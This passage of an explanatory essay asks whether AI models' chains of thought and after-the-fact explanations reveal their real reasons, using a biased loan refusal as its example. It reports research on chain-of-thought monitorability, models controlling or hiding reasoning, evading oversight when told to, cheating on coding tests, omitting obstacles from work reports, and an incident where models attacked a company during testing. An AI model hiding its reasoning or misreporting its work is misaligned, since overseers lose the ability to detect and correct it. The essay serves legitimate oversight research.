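times, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a problem of 40 steps, this is 240/60 − 1, or three times. The numbers are invented, and nobody can count the steps of an ordinary task this neatly, but any transformer with a fixed number of layers has some such limit.

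The argument also requires that people can read what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues think they usually can, because models learn to write from human text and so tend to use words in a chain much as people do. They call the combined claim the externalized reasoning property: for hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain as working memory, and by default humans can understand that chain. The first part follows from the architecture, but the second is an observation about current models and could stop being true. A model might come to use ordinary words with meanings its readers don't know, and earlier research found that language models trained only on outcomes can drift away from readable English.

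Even when both claims hold, they show only that some of the reasoning is in the chain. Suppose the lender's agent works out what a borrower owes after 60 uneven payments, with late fees that depend on each month's balance. Without a calculator, it must write down at least some of the balances. But reading Hillside files less generously might take only a step or two, which the model could do in its activations at any point. Korbak and colleagues accept this and warn that a chain for a hard task could contain only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating ones stay hidden.

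Models also write down much reasoning that they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this propensity, as opposed to necessity. They don't know how many of the incriminating statements that researchers have found in chains of thought, such as "Let's hack", are due to propensity and how many to necessity. The difference matters because propensity is easier to lose. For instance, if a developer starts rewarding shorter chains, a model may stop writing the reasoning it doesn't need to write down.

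### Long calculations and quick verdicts

A chain of reasoning deserves some trust for work like the agent's debt calculation. If the final figure is right, the agent probably used the balances in the chain. If it is wrong, a reader can look for the month where the error occurred.

Our applicant's refusal is different because none of the points on a lender's scorecard depends on another, so a transformer could in principle calculate them in parallel. Nobody knows whether a language model judges a file the way a scorecard does, but it can give a verdict without writing a chain of thought. If it writes one anyway, nothing in the architecture forces it to include the deciding factor.

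This also explains how the argument can hold despite the low acknowledgement rates in hint tests. Adopting a professor's suggested answer takes hardly any reasoning, so a model can do it without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues object that faithfulness tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write. Their objection is fair, but only for long calculations, not quick verdicts.

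### How much a model can do without a chain

How much a model can work out in a single pass varies between models and has recently increased a lot. *Think Fast* (2026) measured this limit by giving models tasks and allowing no chain of thought. It reported the results as time horizons, where a model's horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Based on the trend up to April 2026, the paper predicted that horizons without chain of thought could pass seven minutes by 2028.

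OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute arrived at about 30 minutes using mathematics alone. On some of the individual tests, the two models answered correctly, without a chain, this often:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Linked lookups, up to ten in a row | 63% | 100% |
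| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The estimate in minutes is shaky. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 task sets, and a test a model almost always passes can't show where it starts to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary task sets that would take a person between two and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the best-fit horizon from 150 minutes to about 19 minutes. Other assumptions about the imaginary tasks gave medians between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. On the 16 real task sets that gave a usable result on their own, the median horizon was two or three minutes, but that figure leaves out the tasks Astra does best.

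The scores in the table are better evidence because they don't depend on imaginary tasks. Astra had a different prompt that helped it answer at once, but that seems unlikely to account for gains of 50 or 60 points. The linked lookups are the strongest evidence because each one needs the result of the last, and according to the serial-steps argument, a single pass can do only a limited number of such steps. Astra did ten without an error, but it failed most of the Sudoku and KenKen puzzles, so a limit remains.

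The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many consecutive steps it requires. A task can take someone half an hour because there is a lot to read, but a transformer reads in parallel. A loan officer might spend twenty minutes on a hardship application, mostly reading bank statements. A model may need only a few consecutive steps for the same application, even though the input is long.

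The researchers also found that meaningless text can help. When they added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. The filler test described earlier checks for this effect. Because of it, a better score with a chain than without one doesn't by itself show that the words in the chain mattered.

Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought it "extremely concerning" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". OpenAI accepts that this ability is a problem for monitoring. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that Astra's chains of thought reveal less about what it did than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

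To measure this, OpenAI has a second model read the chain and answer a question about the first model's behaviour, such as whether a hint changed its answer. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the second model detects, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the second model clears. Detecting 80% and clearing 90% gives a score of 0.72, while flagging every case gives 0. Scores generally rose with the length of the chain, as one would expect if longer chains contain more of the reasoning. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, and OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to Astra's shorter chains, some of which were empty or nearly so.

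On some tests the gap closed once the chains were long enough, but it didn't close on a set of health questions in which the added influence was a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chains gave what OpenAI describes as an independent-looking rationale. This result most resembles the applicant's case, since an opinion, like a postcode, can influence a judgement without adding any steps. Astra's final answers to these questions cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, even though Young found that answers usually mention less than chains do. A lender wanting to know what its system discloses would have to check both the chains and the final answers.

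### How far a model can shape its chain

A chain would be more trustworthy if the model had little control over how the chain was written. OpenAI tests this by giving the model ordinary problems along with an instruction about the chain, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The model's controllability is the share of chains that comply. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when asked probably can't leave out an awkward fact either.

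In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported how well 13 models followed instructions about their chains of thought, on a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in the chain that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, it also fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

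Six months later, OpenAI reported a rise in compliance. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra writes shorter chains, which are easier to control, but the comparison uses chains of similar length, so brevity doesn't explain the rise.

OpenAI gives two examples. In the first, the models were told to alternate capital and small letters in their chain of thought. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain discussing the instruction and then broke it, while Astra followed it throughout as it solved a particle physics problem. In the second, the models had to name an official known by a nickname without reasoning about the question. Astra's chain described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, and its answer was correct. The question only required Astra to remember a name, so it didn't need the chain to find the answer and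 could write about anything there.

Controllability is a proxy. A high score doesn't show that a model conceals anything, because the test measures whether the model follows style instructions, such as a user's request to write in lowercase. OpenAI says an ideal test would use models that naturally pursue bad goals and check whether they could disguise their reasoning. The monitorability scores are also proxies, since they come from a limited set of artificial tasks.

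The rise removes a reason for confidence. In March, a lender could argue that nobody had much influence over what its system's chain contained, but whoever writes the instructions for a model like Astra has quite a lot. A lender could tell the system never to mention addresses in its reasoning, perhaps to prevent discrimination. The system might comply while the address still affected its verdicts, and a regulator who searched the chains for "Hillside" would find nothing.

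According to passages of GPT-6.2 Astra's system card quoted in the newsletter thezvi, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to avoid oversight, and GPT-6.2 Astra did better in some tests. But OpenAI saw no sign that GPT-6 Astra could hide reasoning that a task required. If that finding holds up, the serial-steps argument still works for hard tasks, though fewer tasks now count as hard.

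OpenAI also reports in the GPT-6.2 card that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, so a lender would have reason to check an agent's closing report against its log. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertises better results with fewer output tokens, including 22% fewer than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work. Part of that saving may come from shorter chains of thought, and shorter length was the main reason GPT-6 Astra's chains revealed less than its predecessor's.

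### Why control increased

Nobody has fully explained the change. OpenAI found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what happened to the small open model in March. The rise correlated with a growing ability to work without a chain. This makes some sense, because a model that doesn't need its chain for the problem can use it for something else, like the sunlight on the desk, but the correlation doesn't establish that one caused the other.

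One possible cause is training that scores the chain itself. If a developer rewards chains for looking good, a model may learn to write chains that look good whatever it is doing. OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra. But such pressure can arise by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses how OpenAI mistakenly scored chains while training some earlier models. OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably didn't substantially affect monitorability, and the reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the mistake would otherwise have caused.

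Pressure can also be indirect, and OpenAI's assurance about Astra doesn't cover that. Korbak and colleagues point out that largely the same weights produce the chain and the answer, so training the answers to please people could change the chains too. Pretraining data may also matter, since it probably now includes a fair amount of public discussion about developers reading chains of thought.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

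The suspected cause that has attracted the most attention is an architectural change called recurrent depth. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, a block of layers runs several times before the model produces a token. Between runs, the block's output goes back into the block as a list of numbers, without becoming text.

Suppose the 60-layer model described earlier runs a block of 20 layers four times instead of once. Each pass now goes through the equivalent of 120 layers, enough for 20 steps, so the model has to write down intermediate results only once during the 40-step problem, instead of three times. The loop can also carry more information than written text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits, while the list of several thousand numbers that the loop passes along can hold far more, in a form that people can't read. Some researchers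 call this form neuralese.

Developers have a good reason to want looped transformers, because studies have found that they can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*. His article followed a report by the technology publication The Information that part of Astra used recurrent depth.

The report alarmed several people who work on AI safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if it was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Others worried more about the precedent than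 about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs a forecasting group, said other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring might well get harder, but for reasons unrelated to such changes in architecture. He and his colleagues said they had limited the loops so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. In a post that Semafor quoted, he also told critics that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The system card partly supports him, since OpenAI says there that it is quite confident the architecture didn't cause the change in controllability.

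That assurance doesn't extend to how much a model can do in one pass, which is the ability recurrent depth should increase most directly and which OpenAI found to be correlated with controllability. Pachocki could still be right, because a standard transformer can also learn to use its layers better, and no-chain horizons were growing before Astra. The cleanest test would be to train two models that differ only in the loop and compare them. Outsiders can't do that for Astra because OpenAI has so far only promised to share more about its architecture later.

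It makes little difference to the applicant who is right. Refusing her took few consecutive steps, so even a model without loops didn't need to write out a chain of reasoning. People who depend on chains for long, difficult work, such as an auditor checking the agent's debt calculation, have more to lose.

### A decision derived from its reason

A lender could avoid much of this by building a system in which the stated reason produces the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), by a Stanford-led team, describes one such system, VERDICT, which decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into formal logic. Then a solver, a conventional program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once, derives the decision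 and records the derivation.

A lender's rule might look like this in such a system:

approve if and only if (debt ratio ≤ 40%) and (irregular months ≤ 4, or parental leave explains them)

Suppose the language model reads our applicant's file, enters a debt ratio of 35% and five irregular months, and marks both as observed. The file has no information about leave, and the lender's policy in that case is to assume she took none, so the model enters "no leave" and marks it as imputed. The solver finds that these entries can't satisfy the rule, so the system refuses her.

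The solver then looks for the smallest set of entries that would reverse the decision if changed, which VERDICT calls the pivotal conditions. Here one change is enough, either one fewer irregular month or a record of leave. Because both are equally small, the solver might report only the first, which would be less useful to someone who had been on maternity leave. But the record also lists "no leave" as an assumption, so she could see it and correct it.

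Given the entries, the designers can prove that the recorded derivation led to the decision, that two applicants with the same entries get the same verdict, and that changing the pivotal conditions reverses that verdict. No chain of thought guarantees any of this. If the rule doesn't mention postcodes, a postcode can't affect the solver.

Systems that used only a language model did much worse on the last of these. The team edited patient records to remove the grounds that each system had given for finding a patient ineligible, then ran the system again. The best system changed its verdict in 65.0% of cases and the worst in 26.6%. But a clinician who checked a sample of the edits judged only about 80% of them valid. A system might also have named one real obstacle and left out another, which would make its reasons incomplete but not false. These systems were also inconsistent about missing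 information, and followed an explicit written policy in at most 81% of cases.

The proof covers the entries and the rule as the system encoded them, but not the documents they came from. Before the solver runs, the language model uses its judgement to translate the written policy into a formula, extract the facts, and interpret any instruction about missing data that depends on context. After the solver runs, the model turns the derivation into a readable letter. It could make a mistake at any of these steps.

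On one set of 363 patient-trial pairs, VERDICT disagreed with the official label 59 times. The team traced 31 of these disagreements to how the system filled in missing information and ten to errors in translating the text. Another 14 arose because the labels used a looser standard than strict eligibility. On another set, where the labels came from a panel of AI judges, VERDICT with GPT-4.1 was right 90.2% of the time, against 87.9% for the most accurate system that used the language model alone. So the formal step didn't reduce accuracy, at least on these records, which were synthetic and tidier than a hospital's.

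A clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of one rival, preferring VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases and calling the other three ties. This is evidence from a single reader that the explanations are plausible. The argument that they are faithful depends on the solver, and it holds only as far as the entries are correct.

In a loan system, the old problem could return when the language model extracts the facts. It has to judge whether a cash deposit counts as pay and whether a two-month gap was leave. If it judges Riverside files more generously, the solver will validly derive a refusal from the Hillside entries, and the derivation won't mention the district. But the fault is easier to find than in an ordinary chain of reasoning because each entry is a specific claim. The applicant can check "five irregular months" against her bank statements, and the lender can run the paired test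 on the entries by feeding in twin files and comparing the extracted numbers.

The design also needs a policy that can be written as rules. Clinical trials and many loans come with lists of criteria. But a lender that wants to keep some discretion might include the condition "applicant is reliable", which the language model must mark yes or no. If it marks "no", the solver can prove that the refusal follows, but the applicant still won't know why the model marked her unreliable.

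## Explanations given after the fact, by people and by models

When a model marks an applicant "unreliable", a clerk can ask it why, and it will answer. People also explain their decisions after the fact, and psychologists were testing those explanations long before anyone could ask a model for one. Researchers have since adapted some of those tests for models. The results for people have also led some philosophers to argue that it is unfair to hold a model's reasons to a higher standard than a loan officer's.

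### Choices people explain wrongly

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

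In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had picked to influence later answers. For example, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to say "Tide" more often when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

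When the researchers asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number the pairs had really influenced, which they estimated by subtracting the answers that would have occurred anyway. This ratio, calculated much like the corrected acknowledgement rate in today's hint tests, ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight target words. A ratio above 100% means more students reported an influence than had probably experienced one, so some of their admissions were probably false too.

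People also credit causes that had no effect. In a third study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without the description predicted that it would have much the same effect. Both groups apparently relied on a shared theory of what moves readers.

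Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes seem plausible, much as an outsider would. These explanations are accurate only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If a postcode swayed a human loan officer, he would probably blame the applicant's irregular pay and believe that was the reason.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times with each participant, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. In 354 such trials, participants noticed the swap immediately 46 times, or 13%. Even the most generous count, which included people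 who said afterwards that they had noticed something, was no more than 26% of trials.

People gave reasons for the swapped faces that were as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for their real choices. Some of these reasons could not have been true, such as liking the woman's dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Others could only have come from the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. So a stated reason sometimes reflects the real one, but neither the speaker nor the listener can easily tell when it does. The experiment involved quick judgements of attractiveness with nothing at stake, and people may keep better track of why they refused someone a loan.

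A more extreme case comes from patients whose brain hemispheres were surgically disconnected to treat epilepsy. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) describes researchers showing the word "walk" only to the right hemisphere. The patient gets up and walks, and the left hemisphere, which controls speech but never saw the word, produces a fluent explanation. A model that explains last month's refusal in a new session is in a similar position.

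### Whether the shoppers were wrong

The stocking experiment may be weaker evidence against people's stated reasons than it looks. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop an earlier objection that position did not directly drive the choice. Shoppers usually inspected the stockings from left to right. If they followed the rule "if this pair is at least as good as the last one, prefer it", they would always choose the right-most of several identical pairs. On this account, the shoppers were judging quality, as they said, and position mattered only because it determined the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her.

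*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 philosophical article, makes a related objection. It argues that psychologists have confused a decision process with its causes, when a person could hope to observe only the process by introspection. It also argues that they have confused introspection with reasoning about a decision or remembering it later.

These objections defend the shoppers' self-knowledge well, although the shoppers were still wrong if they thought one pair was better than the others. They give weaker support for relying on stated reasons to hold people accountable. Suppose a loan officer reads an applicant's bank statements more strictly because of a Hillside address, then refuses the loan because the statements show irregular pay. He correctly reports the irregular pay as his direct reason, but doesn't know that the address affected his decision. A regulator looking for discrimination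 still needs to know about the address, because it led to different decisions for two applicants with the same pay.

### When people report accurately

Newell and Shanks set four conditions for a fair test of what people know about their decisions. The questions should concern what directly drove the decision. They should come during the decision or soon after it, and the person should have the same cues available as when deciding. Factors that didn't affect the choice, such as a wish to look sensible, should not distort the answer. Much of the older evidence fails at least one of these conditions. An interview with a loan officer weeks after a refusal, without the file in front of him, would fail too.

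People can do much better under favourable conditions. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature. For each person, the researchers estimated the real weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights. The correlation averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between films, it averaged 0.57. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes.

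Accurate reports alone don't establish introspection. Someone who has just picked the larger home 90 times can work out that size mattered, and so can anyone who watched. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for estimating the weights correctly. The observers' estimates correlated with the real weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The participants' own estimates were more accurate for both, even though they weren't paid for accuracy, so they probably knew something about their decisions that their choices didn't reveal.

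Morris and colleagues also made the task fairly easy by listing every relevant feature on the screen and telling participants beforehand to notice how they chose. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single feature, although the correlations stayed high when these participants were excluded. Individual accuracy still ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits the researchers measured predicted who would do well.

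Professionals have a mixed record too. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which the weights that 13 stockbrokers said they gave to different factors correlated at only 0.34 with the weights they actually used. In another study, family doctors made prescribing decisions and, ten months later, saw 12 charts of prescribing habits, including one based on their own decisions. In 48% of cases, they put their own chart among the three closest to how they had decided, compared with 25% expected by chance.

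A loan officer might describe fairly accurately how she weighs debt against income, because she regards both as relevant and considers them deliberately. The evidence gives less reason to believe her when she says that an applicant's address or religion played no part.

### How Claude explained a sum

In the addition example mentioned at the start, researchers could compare an after-the-fact explanation with the computation it described. Anthropic traced two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One added approximate values, something near 36 and something near 60, and produced a rough total in the low nineties. The other used only the final digits, matching a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 to a number ending in 5, much as a person recalls an entry in a times table.

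Neither path could produce the answer alone. But if the first narrows the total to between 88 and 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the total must be 95.

The carrying method Claude described is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and it justifies the answer, but it is not the method the model used.

The mistake closely fits Nisbett and Wilson's description of people. When asked for a cause, the model gave the one anyone would expect. Checking the sum could not have revealed the mistake, since both methods give 95. Nothing in the exchange suggests an intention to deceive. The model can produce the schoolbook account without access to the method it used, so "confabulation" describes the case better than "lie".

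The example shows that a model can do something and explain it clearly without knowing how it did it. But it covers only one sum in one fairly small model, so it can't establish a general error rate, and Claude might have used the carrying method if it had written out the steps before answering.

### Telling self-knowledge from a good guess

To test whether a model has privileged access to its own states, researchers need a comparison like the one between deciders and observers. Suppose the lender's model predicts its own verdicts on altered loan files with 80% accuracy, and a second model, which has seen only a record of the first model's verdicts, predicts them with 75% accuracy. Only the five-point difference could be evidence of self-knowledge, and it is weak evidence if the second model is less capable or had less training for the task, since that alone could explain the difference.

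Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied this design to language models in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second could, even when the second was more capable overall. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour with further training, its predictions tended to change accordingly. But self-prediction worked only for simple tasks, not for longer or less familiar ones, and a model that correctly predicts its choice may still be unable to identify what caused it.

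A model that explains its lending decisions correctly 95% of the time may be equally useful to a lender whether it introspects or just guesses well. The difference matters when the real cause is unusual. If a decision depended on the applicant's postcode, a guess based on what usually matters in lending would name income instead. The model could identify the postcode only if it had some access to what happened inside it.

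### Planting a thought

A more direct test changes the model's internal state and checks whether the model detects the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this concept injection. To find the pattern for text in capitals, for example, he recorded a model's activations on a prompt written in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Someone reading only the conversation could not tell what he had added.

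When researchers injected a concept into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an unexpected pattern and associated it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best of the models tested, but they succeeded only about 20% of the time, even with the injection at a suitable layer and strength.

Lindsey requires more than a correct answer before calling a model's report on its own state introspective awareness. The report must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must draw on the state through internal processing, not by reading its own output. It must also register the state before reporting it. If researchers stimulate a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" just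 because that word has become likely. Asking whether it notices anything unusual makes it harder for the model to answer correctly in this way, since the injected concept doesn't supply the word "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence that the model registers the state first.

Another of his experiments resembles the card trick with the photographs. He wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude's reply and then asked about it. Claude said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The model therefore seems to check its earlier activations to decide whether it meant what it said. This is better than most people managed with the photographs, but altering those activations can make the model claim a choice it never made.

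Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail these trials and that the injections are unlike anything a model encounters in ordinary use. Even in successful trials, he could verify only that the model had detected something and identified the concept. The model's other remarks, such as that the thought felt "overly intense", may be embellishment.

Other researchers have since reproduced the basic result in models that anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on 821 concepts. Both often detected an injection but frequently named the wrong concept, often "apple". Injections often raised the odds of a yes to the question about injected thoughts by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but made a yes less likely on control questions. This suggests that injections don't just make a model more likely to say yes to anything.

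A system that could detect a disturbance but not identify it would be of little help to our applicant. It might report that something besides her pay had affected its verdict, then name her credit history when the cause was her postcode. It might also detect nothing, because an ordinary bias learned in training may not register as a disturbance.

Accuracy also depends on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether models could detect earlier injections, sometimes with a document about introspection in the prompt. With the document, Qwen2.5-72B was right 88.6% of the time. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so a lender could hardly rely on this ability.

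Researchers also disagree about what the successful reports establish. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discusses a concern that Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces an accurate report that does not depend on the state it describes. For example, an instruction to give weight to addresses might change a loan system's verdicts and also supply the words "I gave weight to the address". The report would be true, but the model could have written it by rereading the instruction. Morris and Plunkett regard the detection of injected concepts as the strongest existing test against this, because a concept such as bread has no obvious connection with the idea that somebody has injected it.

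Alternatively, the injection may make the prompt itself look strange to the model, which then infers that something is wrong. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Lederman and Mahowald have investigated this possibility. If it explained all the successes, the model would be inferring from odd evidence, much as someone who feels dizzy might conclude that a drink was stronger than it tasted. Such an inference could still be a useful warning, but it would be much less than knowing why one refused a loan.

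### Training models to report on themselves

If models have some weak access to their own states, training might strengthen it. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Self-Interpretability*, with a design much like the study of rented homes. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, for example between apartments, according to randomly generated weights for features such as natural light and quiet. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The models could still report, with some accuracy, the weights they had learned. Further training on accurate reports improved their accuracy, including on decisions that the researchers had not trained them to explain.

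This is encouraging for lenders, since credit decisions also weigh one feature against another. But the researchers knew the right answers because they had chosen the weights. Nobody knows the right answers for preferences a model picked up from ordinary training, and a model that can report planted influences may not be able to report those preferences. The training method of Hase and Potts, mentioned earlier, had the same problem.

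Measuring a model's internals can show whether some of its explanations are correct. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe what their internal features represent, how changes to their activations affect the output, and which parts of a prompt influence an answer. The researchers could check each description by experiment. The models could also explain computations that were not in their training examples. A model generally explained itself better than a different model could, even a more capable one, which is some evidence that models have privileged access to their own computations. A description of which words in a loan file affected the decision would be close to what the applicant needs, but it would be only as reliable as the experiments used to train the model.

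OpenAI has tried a different approach, training a model to admit what it did wrong. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025, a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this "confession" only for honesty, and its contents cannot lower the reward for the original answer. A model that cheats on a coding test therefore has no incentive to conceal it afterwards. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

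That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have concealed 22% of its violations (4.4 in every 20). If it had misbehaved in half of them, it would have concealed about 9%. The acknowledgement rate is a share of violations only, so the two measures can't be compared without knowing the rate of misbehaviour.

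Confessions also depend on the model recognising a violation. OpenAI found that many failures to confess came from confusion rather than deliberate concealment, and it presents the method as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it. A loan system that does not recognise its bias as a breach of its instructions might truthfully report that it followed the policy as it understood it, while still giving Hillside applicants worse verdicts.

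### Whether models face a double standard

If people confabulate too, it may seem unfair to reject a model's reasons because they are unfaithful. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics often hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard, partly because they overestimate how transparent human deciders are. A court doesn't examine a judge's brain before accepting her reasons, but checks whether they justify the decision, given the evidence and the aims she was supposed to pursue. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should generally be enough for a machine.

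The argument relies on people's reasons being about as unreliable as a model's, and on institutions being right to accept them anyway. The first claim is only partly true. People can accurately report the features they deliberately weigh, and researchers have a fair idea of when people's reports will be wrong. Researchers know much less about when a model's explanations will be wrong, and what they know can change with the next release. The second claim is true of many institutions, but critics can point to several safeguards that may be why institutions accept people's reasons and that don't work for models.

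A tribunal can cross-examine a loan officer on his reasons and watch for inconsistencies. This probably exposes a lie more easily than a sincere confabulation, in which the officer believes what he is saying. Nisbett and Wilson describe research by Latané and Darley, who found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. Latané and Darley asked participants "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the presence of others had influenced them, and participants persistently denied it.

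A model may also change its explanation to suit the questioner. But a tribunal can test a model in ways it could never test a person. It can ask a thousand fresh copies the same question, none of which remembers any earlier answer, or present the original file again with one fact changed. The possibility of cross-examination is therefore not a clear reason to trust people's explanations more than models'.

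The threat of sanctions doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either. Unlike a model with fixed weights, a loan officer who may lose his job has a reason to be careful and tell the truth. But the threat can't help him report an influence he never noticed, and it gives him a motive to defend his decision.

A better reply is that a loan officer who feels bound by the reason he gave can adopt it as his real rule, even if he confabulated it at first. A model's stated reason has no such effect unless the lender enforces it. Until the lender does, an unfaithful reason from the model is worth less than an equally unfaithful one from the officer.

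The difference in scale matters most. Suppose 50 loan officers each handle 20 Hillside applications, and each officer has an independent 10% chance of a hidden bias that makes him wrongly refuse six of his 20 applicants. On average, five officers will be biased and 30 of the 1,000 applicants will be wrongly refused. If a single model handles all 1,000 applications, with the same 10% chance of the same bias, the average is still 30, but there is a 90% chance that the bias affects nobody and a 10% chance that 300 people are wrongly refused.

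Applicants whom the biased model refuses also have a harder time on appeal. An applicant refused by a biased officer can ask for a second opinion from another officer, who has a 90% chance of not sharing the bias. If the biased model reviews its own refusal, both the second opinion and the explanation come from the model that made the original decision. Applying elsewhere may not help if other lenders use the same model.

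Human errors aren't fully independent. The shoppers nearly all denied that position mattered, and the readers of *Rabbit, Run* shared a mistaken theory about the crib. Officers who grew up with the same prejudice against Hillside might all refuse the same people and give the applicants' pay as the reason. The comparison between 50 officers and one model therefore overstates how much human variety protects applicants, though variety still gives an applicant some chance of a different answer.

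Uniformity also makes a model much easier to test. By running a thousand twin files through one copy, the lender can find a bias that every copy shares, and one correction can remove it from all of them. To learn as much about 50 officers, the lender would have to test each one separately, and they would soon notice that the files came in pairs. So it is reasonable to ask for more evidence about a model than about any one officer, since the model's errors can harm more people and the evidence is easier to collect. It would be just as fair to ask this of a human official who decided every loan in the country.

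## Checking a stated reason against records, repeated runs and internal measurements

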